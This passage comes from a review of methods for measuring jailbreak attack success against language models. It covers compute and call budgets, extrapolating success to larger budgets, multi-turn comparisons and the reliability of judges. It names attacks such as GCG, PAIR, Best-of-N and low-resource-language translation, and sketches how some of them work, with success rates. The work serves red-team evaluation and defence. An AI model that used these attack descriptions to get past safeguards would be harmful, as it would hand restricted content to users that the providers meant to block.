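*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures all of this work on one scale by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer carries out when it runs a model. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations. Attacks that calculate gradients, which show how changing the input would change the output, also need a backward pass, which takes about twice that many operations.

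Their main argument is that attacks with equal success rates after the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. Against an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, three attacks all succeeded on every HarmBench goal within 10 steps. But to succeed on half of the goals, GCG needed an average of 59.3 trillion operations per goal, while JailBroken, which wraps the request in ready-made templates, needed only 9.2 trillion. GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation because each of its steps tries 128 candidate strings on the target.

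FLOPs also do not depend on which graphics card the tester uses or how efficient the software is. A tester can convert them into energy, time or money for a given machine. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare this with the "work factor" in computer security, the effort an attacker needs to break a system. A defender may be satisfied if an attack takes more effort than its result is worth, even if it would eventually succeed.

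Plotting success rate against computation can show that which of two targets is easier to jailbreak depends on the budget. Under PAIR, a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary version at small budgets and harder at large ones. After 10 steps, the success rates were 75% for the safety-trained version and 98% for the ordinary one. The two targets are the same size and faced the same attack, so their curves would probably also have crossed if plotted against target calls. With either unit, a single rate at the maximum budget would not have shown the crossing.

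He and colleagues object that attacks using equal FLOPs can make very different numbers of target calls. A provider can limit how fast a user sends requests, detect repeated attempts and close the account, but it cannot see what the attacker computes elsewhere. They add that outsiders usually cannot calculate a closed model's FLOPs because they do not know how it runs. Testers can count target calls on any model, and every attack of this kind has to make them.

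For this reason, target calls are the better unit for the search budget in comparisons that include closed models. The case for computation is stronger when an attacker can download the target, because no provider can restrict access and the attacker's main constraint is hardware.

Measuring the budget in computation can also mislead when the targets differ in size. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach half of the goals on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Part of that increase arises because each pass through a larger model takes more arithmetic, whether or not the model is harder to jailbreak. GCG's success rate after 10 steps fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was harder to jailbreak, but by much less than the 20-fold increase might suggest.

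The judge also adds to the total computation. In this study, it typically read about 2,000 tokens to assess a reply of about 250. If the judge and the target are the same size, then by the formula, judging a reply takes about eight times as much computation as generating it. Switching to a larger judge would increase the computation counted for every attack, although a real attacker might recognise a useful answer without a judge.

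Neither FLOPs nor target calls include work done before the test. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which also counted FLOPs, notes that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero computation. In the Fair ASR tests, one hand-written template from the CodeAttack attack succeeded on 62% of HarmBench goals on Llama 3.1 8B with a single call. The call count omits the time people spent writing the template, and the attack may stop working once developers train against it.

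### Cost per success and discounted rates

A curve is harder to quote than a single number, so some researchers combine success and effort into one figure. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested a defence that makes the target assess the whole conversation before it replies. They measured the attacker's cost per success:

```
cost per success = mean budget used per goal / ASR
```

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of goals after 5 calls each and uses its full limit of 20 calls on the rest. The mean is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 calls per goal, or 14 / 0.4 = 35 calls per success. If the tester raises the limit to 50 and the attack succeeds on no further goals, the mean rises to 32 calls per goal, or 80 per success. The target now appears to take more than twice as many calls to jailbreak, although the attack succeeded on the same goals after the same number of calls.

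The average number of calls per success also doesn't show what share of goals an attack reaches. An attack that uses 2 calls per goal and reaches 10% of goals averages 20 calls per success. An attack that uses 18 calls per goal and reaches 90% has the same average, but it is far more dangerous to a developer who needs to protect against every request on the list.

Miah and colleagues compared the attacker's effort per success with and without the defence. For a multi-turn attack called ICON, the defence raised this effort 122-fold. Most of the increase came from the drop in success rate from 86.7% to 1.7%, a factor of about 52. The attacker's mean effort per goal rose only about 2.3-fold.

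The 1.7% is 2 successes out of 120 goals. With one success, the 122 would have roughly doubled, with three it would have fallen to about 80, and with none it would have been undefined. The result shows that the defence works well against ICON, but two successes are too few to estimate the multiple precisely.

The unit of effort also varies between attacks. Miah and colleagues counted turns for Crescendo and X-Teaming, independent attempts for Foot-in-the-Door, and search iterations for Chain of Attack. The difference in units doesn't matter when they compare the same attack with and without the defence, but 10 turns and 10 attempts are not the same amount of work.

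He and colleagues report the average number of target calls per goal, which has the same weakness as other averages. On Llama 3.1 8B with a limit of 100 calls, TAP averaged 16.2 and Best-of-N 27.4. TAP looks better by that measure, even though Best-of-N reached more goals. The average equals the area above the ASR-budget curve, so it adds no information for a reader who has the curve.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead give a late success less credit than an early one. They reason that each extra call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A failure scores 0, and a success scores

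```
1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²
```

where K is the number of target calls after the first and N is the most that the attack could make. A success on the first call scores 1 and a success on the last possible call scores 0.8. The discounted success rate is the average score over all goals.

The choice of a 0.2 penalty can decide which attack ranks first. On Mistral 7B, PAIR succeeded on 31% of requests and a single-message persuasion attack on 25%. The discount lowered PAIR's score to 24.8%, just below the persuasion attack. With a penalty of 0.19, PAIR would have stayed ahead at 25.1%. Menon and Cheng did not test how likely a provider is to detect an attack after a given number of calls, so nothing in the experiment supports choosing 0.2 over 0.19.

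PAIR's discounted score was exactly 0.8 times its ordinary ASR on all three targets. Menon and Cheng explain that PAIR used all 20 of its iterations, so every success received the maximum penalty. The discount therefore doesn't show when PAIR first succeeded.

Because the formula divides by each attack's own maximum, it also gives different scores for the same number of calls. GCG had a limit of 250 steps in this study, so a success at step 20 would score about 0.999, while a PAIR success at call 20 scores 0.8. Using the same N for every attack would remove this problem. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the ordinary ASR next to the discounted one, which at least shows readers the size of the penalty.

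### Fifty messages or ten conversations

Suppose that a multi-turn attack and its single-message baseline each get 50 calls to the target model per goal. The attacker can send 50 single messages, each in a new conversation, or hold 10 conversations of five turns. Assume that a single message succeeds 2% of the time, a five-turn conversation succeeds 10% of the time and only at its last turn, and all attempts are independent.

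| Target calls allowed | Single messages | Five-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 9 | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 19.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 65.1% |

With 50 target calls each, single messages and five-turn conversations are almost equally effective, although comparing one message with one conversation makes the conversation look five times as effective. If a single message succeeds with probability p, a five-turn conversation has to succeed with a probability above 1 − (1 − p)^5 to do better than five single messages. For p = 2%, that threshold is 9.6%.

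Several published comparisons don't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of extra attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the gain to the way the attack adapts over the conversation. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Five single messages would probably do worse than that because real goals differ in difficulty, so the conversation may well have helped, but the comparison cannot show by how much. *MultiBreak* (2026) also compares single prompts with longer dialogues, allowing one attempt at each. *Not All Turns Matter* comes closer to an equal comparison by allowing five turns per conversation and giving single-turn attacks roughly as many target calls, for instance five iterations of PAIR.

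Even with the same number of calls to the target, multi-turn conversations use more tokens than single messages, because the target processes the whole conversation again at every turn. If each message has 100 tokens and each reply 300, the inputs in a five-turn conversation contain 100, 500, 900, 1,300 and 1,700 tokens. Including replies, ten such conversations use 60,000 tokens, while 50 single messages use 20,000. An attacker who pays by the token would therefore pay more for the conversations, and a test that limited both methods to 20,000 tokens would allow only about three conversations.

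He and colleagues say that their protocol does not yet cover multi-turn attacks. In their tests, the target receives only the current prompt on each call, so any call can succeed without help from the ones before it. In a conversation, the early calls may only prepare for the later ones. A limit of 9 calls pays for one complete five-turn conversation and four turns of another, which is why single messages lead at 9 calls in the example but not at 10. Before applying the protocol to conversations, a tester needs rules for the following cases:

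- **Hidden calls.** Side calls such as the ones Chain of Attack makes should count, as should refusals that the attacker deletes.
- **Early successes.** The tester has to decide whether a success before the last turn counts. In the example, only the last turn could succeed, but in a real test an earlier reply might already fulfil the request.
- **Unfinished conversations.** When the limit falls in the middle of a conversation, the attack should stop there. Letting it finish would give longer conversations extra calls.
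- **Attacks that plan around the limit.** An attacker that knows it has three calls left might write a shorter plan. Its results at 10 calls may then differ from the first 10 calls of a 50-call run, so the tester has to run each budget separately.

If an attack behaves the same way whatever the limit, one run is enough. The tester records which target call first succeeded on each goal and reads off the ASR at every budget up to the maximum. Zhang and colleagues needed separate runs because their two settings also gave the attacks different numbers of retries and prepared plans. To make a claim about an attacker with ten times the maximum number of calls, the tester needs a longer run or a way to estimate the rest of the curve.

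## Estimating success at budgets that were not tested

The success rate at one attempt is not enough to estimate the rate at many, because it does not show how the successes are spread over the goals. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack 100 times on each of 100 goals. Successes made up 3.2% of responses from Llama 3.3 70B with SAGE, a defence that makes the target assess each request before answering, and 2.8% from Gemma 2 9B with SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases the request several times and takes a vote. The 316 successes on Llama fell on 22 goals, while the 275 on Gemma fell on 54, so the success rates at 100 attempts were 22% and 54%.

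### A model of how goals differ

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced a method called SABER that estimates this spread from a small test and uses it to predict the rate at larger budgets. SABER assumes that each goal has its own fixed probability of success per attempt, p, and that attempts at a goal are independent. Across goals, p follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The predicted success rate after N attempts per goal is

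```
ASR(N)  = 1 − B(a, b+N) / B(a, b)
B(x, y) = Γ(x) Γ(y) / Γ(x+y)
```

B is the beta function, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula follows from the chance that all N attempts at a goal fail, (1−p)^N. The height of the Beta curve at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and the area under this expression is B(a, b). Multiplying the expression by (1−p)^N raises the second exponent by N, so the area becomes B(a, b+N). Dividing B(a, b+N) by B(a, b) gives the average share of goals that the attacker has not achieved after N attempts.

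The rate at one attempt is a/(a+b), so two targets can have the same rate but different values of a and b. The table compares two such targets with a third on which every goal has the same p.

| Attempts per goal | a = 1, b = 9 | a = 0.1, b = 0.9 | p = 10% for every goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 92% | 41% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 53% | 100% |

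With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, about 8% of goals succeed on more than half of attempts, and 62% have less than a 1% chance of success per attempt. With a = 1 and b = 9, only 9% of goals have less than a 1% chance. The two targets would look equally safe in a test with one attempt per goal, but after 100 attempts per goal the attacker would have reached more than twice as many goals on the second target as on the first.

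When the number of attempts N is large, the share of goals not yet reached shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a). Ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth of those goals unreached if a = 1, but about four fifths if a = 0.1. The formula from Feng and colleagues therefore implies that a small a means slow growth, although they write at one point that it means fast growth.

### Fitting and testing SABER

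To fit the model, the tester makes n attempts at each of K goals and counts the successes on each goal, k_i. The best values of a and b are the ones that make these counts most probable, which means maximising

```
sum over goals of log B(k_i + a, n − k_i + b)  −  K log B(a, b)
```

This approach accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a goal's success rate from a few attempts. If 10 attempts at a goal all fail, the goal might be impossible, but if each attempt had a 5% chance of success, all 10 would still fail about 60% of the time.

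Many multi-turn attacks make no further attempts at a goal after the first success. The formula still applies if the tester enters one success for that goal and replaces n with the number of attempts it took. Feng and colleagues tested unequal numbers of attempts, but they chose the numbers at random and did not stop after a success.

For most of their predictions, they used a version that starts from the measured rate at n attempts and needs only a:

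```
ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^a
```

For example, an attack called ADV-LLM reached about 63% of goals on GPT-4.1 mini after 100 attempts, and the fitted a was 0.16. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unreached 37% by 0.1^0.16, or 0.69, which leaves about 25%. The predicted success rate is therefore about 75%, and the measured rate was 75.2%.

The full test covered 12 combinations of three single-message attacks, two targets (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges, using the 159 standard HarmBench test goals. For each combination, Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 responses per goal, fitted the model to 100 of them and predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.7 percentage points and the largest was 6.1. The paper's introduction gives a smaller average, 1.25, which does not match the 12 errors the paper lists.

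The average error is low partly because six of the measured rates were above 97%, where a prediction has little room to be wrong. Predictions for the other six were off by an average of 2.5 points. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, so a developer who relied on them would usually have thought the target slightly safer than it was.

SABER's average error was much smaller than the baseline's, which was 12 points. But the baseline assigns zero probability of success to any goal with no successes in 100 attempts, so it predicts almost no growth in the success rate beyond that budget. Any method that predicted a continued rise could have done better.

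A smaller test made the predictions only a little worse. The average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per goal and 1.3 with 200. With about 8,000 responses in total, the error stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 points whether the tester spread them over 40, 80 or 159 goals. Predicting the number of attempts needed to succeed on 95% of goals was harder. In three cases, SABER predicted 466 attempts when the true number was 484, 382 when it was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

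The data also contain a real change in the order of two targets. Under an attack that randomly alters letters, the fitted parameters imply a one-attempt success rate of about 5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 15% on GPT-4.1 mini. After 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 98% on Llama and 93% on GPT-4.1 mini. Under the second judge, the one-attempt rates were 3% on Llama and 13% on GPT-4.1 mini, but the final rates were nearly equal, at 88% and 89%. Llama therefore lost its large initial advantage in resisting the attack under both judges, but it became the less resistant target only under the first.

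### The earlier power law

Before SABER, Hughes and colleagues had found a simpler pattern in their Best-of-N results:

```
−log ASR(N) ≈ c × N^(−d)
```

The constants c and d differ between targets. This power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, so a tester can extend the line to larger budgets.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this power law is surprising, because the negative log of the success rate for a single goal should fall exponentially, which is much faster. They confirmed the exponential fall in the Best-of-N data for 159 HarmBench goals and explained the slower overall fall by the differences between goals. As the easier goals drop out, further progress depends on harder and harder ones.

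They proved that this produces a power law when the distribution of p follows a power law close to zero. A Beta distribution meets this condition, and d then equals a. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every goal within the budget, so no group of very hard goals slowed the rise.

Even when the power law holds, fitting a line to the early results can give a poor forecast. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that ordinary regression treats the points as independent and equally precise, although they all come from the same responses and some are much less precise than others. The curve may also have a different slope at small budgets than at large ones. They fitted a Beta distribution to the success counts instead, as SABER later did. After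 100 attempts, an easy goal is almost certain to have succeeded whether its p is 25% or 75%, so the rate at large budgets depends on the hardest goals. They therefore recommend giving more attempts to the goals that have succeeded least.

### Goals that never succeed

A Beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted rate always approaches 100%. But if a filter blocks a request every time, no number of attempts will help. Feng and colleagues suggest handling this with a zero-inflated model, in which a share of goals, z, has a success probability of exactly zero:

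```
ASR(N) = (1 − z) × [1 − B(a, b+N) / B(a, b)]
```

The rate now levels off at 1 − z. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues needed this version because many of their goals never succeeded in 100 tries. They fitted it to three targets that used the SAGE defence:

| Target | Measured, 100 tries | Model, 100 tries | Model, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
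| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

On all three targets, the Beta model predicted a lower success rate for 1,000 tries than the attack had already reached with 100. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of success rates across goals, which had two peaks. The attack succeeded on nearly every try for some goals and only rarely for a long tail of others. A Beta distribution can have peaks at 0 and 1, but its two parameters cannot set the size of each peak and the length of the tail separately.

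The evidence is strongest for Llama. In a repeat of the experiment, the attack reached 69 goals on Llama, so chance is unlikely to explain a 12-point miss. On Gemma it reached only 8 goals the second time, which is close to the fitted model's 9.3%. The fit used the method of moments, which matches summary figures such as the average, and did not start from the measured rate as SABER's main version does. The result therefore shows that the zero-inflated Beta fitted badly here, but not how large SABER's own error would have been.

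SABER's own data showed some signs of this problem. Feng and colleagues checked whether the counts in each of their 12 combinations were consistent with a Beta distribution. Nine passed, two failed, and one, which had the 6.1-point error, was marginal. They attribute the poor fits to too many goals with a p near 0 or 1.

Adding z also creates a problem, because 100 tries are too few to distinguish impossible goals from very hard ones. A goal with p = 0.1% has a 90% chance of failing all 100 tries, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Two statistical models can therefore fit the results of the same 100 tries equally well and give very different forecasts for 1,000.

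### Attacks that learn from earlier replies

All these models assume that a goal's chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues say that this assumption excludes adaptive jailbreaks. It clearly fails when each call to the target within a conversation is counted as an attempt. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* that a failed attack's chance of succeeding in five more turns depended on how much of the earlier conversation it kept.

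A tester can instead count each conversation as one attempt. This works if every restart repeats the same procedure and carries nothing over from the last one. But X-Teaming and ActorBreaker change their approach when they restart, so their chance of success per conversation may rise if later plans are better, or fall if the best plans come first. An attack with ten plans per goal might closely match the predicted success rate for ten conversations, then stop improving because it has no plans left.

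One alternative is to estimate the chance of success separately for each attempt. *Helpful to a Fault*, a study of AI agents that carry out harmful tasks, *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), does this for a sequence of attack strategies:

```
h(s)   = chance that attempt s succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed
ASR(N) = 1 − [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × ... × [1 − h(N)]
```

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies the same idea to the turns of a conversation, although it studies wrong answers rather than jailbreaks. This method allows the chance to change over time, but predicting beyond the last measured attempt requires an assumption about later values of h.

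The value of h can fall even if the attacker is not running out of ideas, because the easy goals succeed early and the later attempts are all on hard ones. In the example with a = 1 and b = 9, h drops from 10% on the first attempt to 0.9% on the hundredth, although no single goal becomes harder. *Helpful to a Fault* allows for this by giving each goal its own baseline.

### Holding out the largest budget

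The tester can check any of these models most directly by predicting a result that was measured but left out of the fit. With 50 conversations per goal, the tester can fit the model to the first 10, predict the success rate at 50 and compare it with the measured rate. If the attack's strategy depends on how many conversations it is allowed, the 10 conversations have to come from a separate run limited to 10.

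The tester should check the predictions against measured rates for each target, because a statistical model can predict well for one target and badly for another. If it predicts 60% for both targets at 50 conversations, but the measured rates are 61% and 72%, it has missed an 11-point difference and is not a sound basis for comparing the same targets at 500 conversations. Repeating the largest run shows how much of the prediction error could be due to chance, which matters most when successes are as rare as they were on Gemma.

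A successful check supports only a limited extrapolation. An accurate prediction from 10 conversations to 50, a fivefold increase, is little evidence that a hundredfold extrapolation would be accurate. The check can also miss a limit built into the attack. If an attack has ten plans, a model fitted to the first five conversations may predict the tenth correctly and still be wrong about the eleventh, after the plans run out. If the check fails, the tester can still report the measured curve without extrapolating, as Zhang and colleagues did at 100 tries.

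## Choosing and checking the judge

A success rate at any budget, whether measured or predicted, depends on the verdicts of the judge used. Another judge may give a very different rate for the same responses, and a judge that makes more mistakes on one target than on another can reverse the two targets' ranking.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge checks a response against a list of refusal phrases and counts it as a success if it contains none of them. This check takes little compute and always gives the same verdict for the same response, but a response can avoid every phrase on the list and still contain nothing useful. Moderation classifiers flag toxic or unsafe text, but Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can be toxic without fulfilling the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language.

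Judges built for jailbreak tests compare the response with the goal. Mu tested six of them:

- HarmBench's judge is a version of Llama 2 13B trained to recognise whether a response is an instance of the requested behaviour.
- JailbreakBench asks a general language model for a single verdict.
- JailbreakRadar asks a language model whether the response adds content of its own, gives or offers some of what the attacker wanted, and stays on topic.
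- StrongREJECT asks a language model whether the response is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is.
- JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.
- JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the response before judging them.

StrongREJECT's rubric rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5 and combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

```
score = 0                                          if the target refused
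score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8     otherwise
```

A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. It would count as a success at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

Mu ran the five judges that need a general language model on the same model, so that differences in their results came from the judging method. On 400 human-labelled responses, JADES matched the human label 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. JADES's developers also built this set, which could have favoured their judge, but JADES came first on a second set too.

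The second set had 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successes. JailbreakBench's judge was right on 85.5% of the responses, while a judge that rejected everything would have been right on 78%. The published percentages imply that JailbreakBench's judge accepted 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 successes. Its success rate of 26% was close to the true 22% only because these two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so a judge can report nearly the right rate and still get many individual responses wrong.

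A panel combines several judges, and its voting rule determines which errors it makes. If all members must agree, the panel accepts fewer false successes but misses more real ones. If one vote is enough, the opposite happens. Franco's rule of four votes out of five falls between the two.

People usually provide the labels for checking the other judges, but they are slow and do not always agree. Three annotators labelled each response in Mu's first set, and their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

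In a multi-turn test, the tester also has to decide how much of the conversation the judge reads. As Zhang and colleagues note, a target may refuse the final request after giving useful information in earlier turns. A judge that reads only the last reply would score this attack as a failure, while one that reads the whole conversation might not.

### The same responses under different judges

In *MT-JailBench*, requiring three judges to agree lowered the success rates of all five attacks in the runs with 50 interactions. The judges were the five-point judge and the yes/no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door.

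| ASR (%), own judge → all three judges | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 → 64.8 | 24.1 → 19.0 | 72.3 → 64.8 | 61.0 → 52.8 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 → 72.6 | 56.6 → 37.7 | 89.9 → 79.3 | 76.6 → 59.5 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 → 43.4 | 35.2 → 25.8 | 59.8 → 37.1 | 52.2 → 29.6 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 → 49.1 | 81.1 → 20.8 | 97.5 → 44.0 | 83.7 → 41.5 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 → 17.6 | 71.1 → 12.0 | 92.5 → 23.3 | 93.1 → 25.2 |

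Each attack's own judge is one of the three, so the rates could only fall, but some fell much further than others. On GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door dropped from 86.8% to 17.6% and from third place to last. Crescendo dropped only from 74.2% to 64.8% and rose from fourth place to second.

The comparison between targets changed less. Under Chain of Attack, the success rate on Llama 3 70B was 5 points higher than on GPT-4o when scored by the attack's own judge, and 5 points lower when scored by all three judges. Each gap is only 8 goals, so chance could explain the reversal. With the same change in judging, the attack's gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 grew from 11 points to 28.

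Zhang and colleagues report no human labels for these responses, so the unanimous verdicts are stricter but not necessarily more accurate. They may also understate what some attacks can do. Chain of Attack, for example, stops searching when its own judge accepts a response. If that response is weak, a few more turns might have produced one that all three judges would accept.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger disagreement between judges. One of their attacks translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Hmong, and translates the response back. Its success rate across 50 requests and three targets was 96.0% when judged by a keyword list, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by Qwen3 30B with the StrongREJECT rubric. The attack ranked first of eight under the keyword list and the classifier, and last under the rubric.

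Manual review showed that 31 of the 50 final responses from one target, Vicuna 7B, merely translated the request back into English. The keyword list counts these responses as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrase.

The rubric was not always the strictest judge. DeepInception, the attack with a fictional template, had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric. Part of the disagreement may come from how the test handled attacks with several responses per goal. The keyword list counted a goal as a success if any response passed, the classifier judged one response that another model had picked, and the rubric judge scored every response and kept the highest score.

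Nguyen and colleagues did not check the rubric judge against human labels either. The judge, Qwen3 30B, also wrote the messages for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under the rubric at 52.7% but scored 6.7% with the classifier. They warn that using one model in both roles may have affected the results.

### How judge errors change a comparison

A judge can accept a failed response or reject a successful one. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts. Suppose that the target gives one response per goal and that a share α of the responses are real successes. The judge accepts TPR × α of the responses correctly and FPR × (1 − α) by mistake, so the expected success rate is

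```
E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)
```

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable targets and still make one look safer. In their example, half of each target's responses are real successes, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
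| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

Targets A and B each give 100 responses, of which 50 are real successes for the attacker. On A, the judge accepts 38 of the successes and 8 of the failures, for a measured success rate of 46%. On B, it accepts 45 of the successes and 15 of the failures, for a measured rate of 60%. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each target, but most of its mistakes on A are successes it missed, while most on B are failures it accepted.

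With these error rates, a safer target can look less safe. If the true attack success rates were 60% for A and 40% for B, the expected measured rates would be 52% for A and 54% for B.

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both targets, the expected order of the targets stays correct as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. The expected gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. For example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on both targets would turn a true gap of 20 points into 12. Equal error rates therefore matter more for ranking targets than high overall accuracy.

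False positives distort the attack success rate (ASR) most when the target is robust. Suppose that 2% of responses are real successes and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The expected measured ASR is 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the apparent successes are false.

Judges' error rates vary between real target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), which reports that Claude 2.1 often gave a kind of safe response that the judges misclassified as harmful. Other models rarely caused this error. In the same paper, Claude Haiku appeared safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with attack success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a language-model judge, with rates of 64% and 36%.

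Reply length may also affect the judge's accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues found that the measured success rate on HarmBench fell as targets wrote longer responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge error caused the drop, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless.

The multi-turn test in *MultiBreak* shows a larger reversal, this time with human labels to check the judges against. The Llama Guard classifier gave the scripted conversations a success rate of 83.3% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 74.8% on GPT-4.1 mini, while a GPT judge gave 26.6% and 80.4%. The GPT judge matched the human labels on 91.3% of the labelled responses from GPT-4.1 mini but only 13.4% of those from DeepSeek, where it made no false positives but missed most of the successes. The 54-point gap it found between the targets is therefore probably due mainly to its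 errors. Llama Guard matched the human labels on 77% and 79% of responses from the two targets, but it counted 60% of DeepSeek's harmless responses as successful attacks and none of GPT-4.1 mini's.

### Judges inside a search

The attack may stop too early if the in-loop judge wrongly reports a success, and it makes unnecessary calls to the target if the judge misses one. When the same judge also decides the final result, its false positives raise the measured success rate, and an attack that keeps the highest-scoring responses will tend to select those false positives.

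Even without such selection, a larger search produces more false successes. Suppose that a target gives 50 harmless responses to a goal and the judge wrongly accepts each with a probability of 2%. If the errors are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one false success:

```
1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 64%
```

If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, its errors are independent, and one flagged response counts as a successful attack, a test with 50 responses per goal would report an ASR of about 64% for a target that never gave a harmful answer. With 10 responses per goal, it would report 18%. If the judge's false-positive rate were 0.5% on another equally safe target, the reported ASR at 50 responses would be 22%. The 1.5-point difference in false-positive rates would therefore produce a 42-point difference in ASR between the two targets.

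A judge that misreads one response will probably misread others like it, so real errors are not independent. They fall on fewer goals than independent errors would, and the reported rate is lower than the formula predicts. A tester can also require two accepted responses per goal, which cuts the 64% in the example to 26%, but this rule misses goals on which the attack succeeded only once.

Panfilov and colleagues found that the choice of in-loop judge made little difference when the attacker had many attempts. This finding concerns only how well the judge steers the attack, so it is consistent with the evidence that judges matter. Because they scored every reply afterwards, the in-loop judge's errors could not add false successes to the results or hide real ones, and up to 25 tries gave the attacker time to recover from poor guidance. A different final judge could still have changed the verdict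 on any reply. The in-loop judge probably matters more when the attacker has few attempts, or when the attack stops at the first success the judge reports.

### Accuracy on responses to attacks

Developers often validate a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless responses, but attacks can produce incoherent, off-topic or only superficially compliant text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on responses from four open models to five attacks: repeated plain requests, GCG, a version of GCG that optimises against a judge's score, Best-of-N and PAIR. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated willingness to comply, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful.

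People saw only responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had already accepted, and they judged 1,437 of these, or 22%, to be harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of the responses to plain requests from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. Accuracy also varied by attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one, which would be 50% with guessing, was 64% for GCG and 48% for the version of GCG that optimises against a judge.

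These figures do not apply to every response a target gives, because the StrongREJECT filter had removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The test is still relevant to many automated attacks because it resembles the task of a final judge that receives only the responses an in-loop judge has accepted.

Requiring a panel of judges to agree will not remove errors if the judges share the same weaknesses. When checked against the labels, the four judges almost always agreed with each other on some goals and were still wrong. Responses that three judges had misjudged were also much harder than average for the fourth to judge correctly.

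Schwinn and colleagues then selected the 41 goals with the highest judge accuracy as a more reliable test set. Average accuracy on these goals was 70%. Some of the improvement may disappear on new responses, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the goals and to measure accuracy.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 responses that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate their classifier. Three people labelled each response. Precision is the share of accepted responses that people also judged harmful, and recall is the true-positive rate. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

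| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
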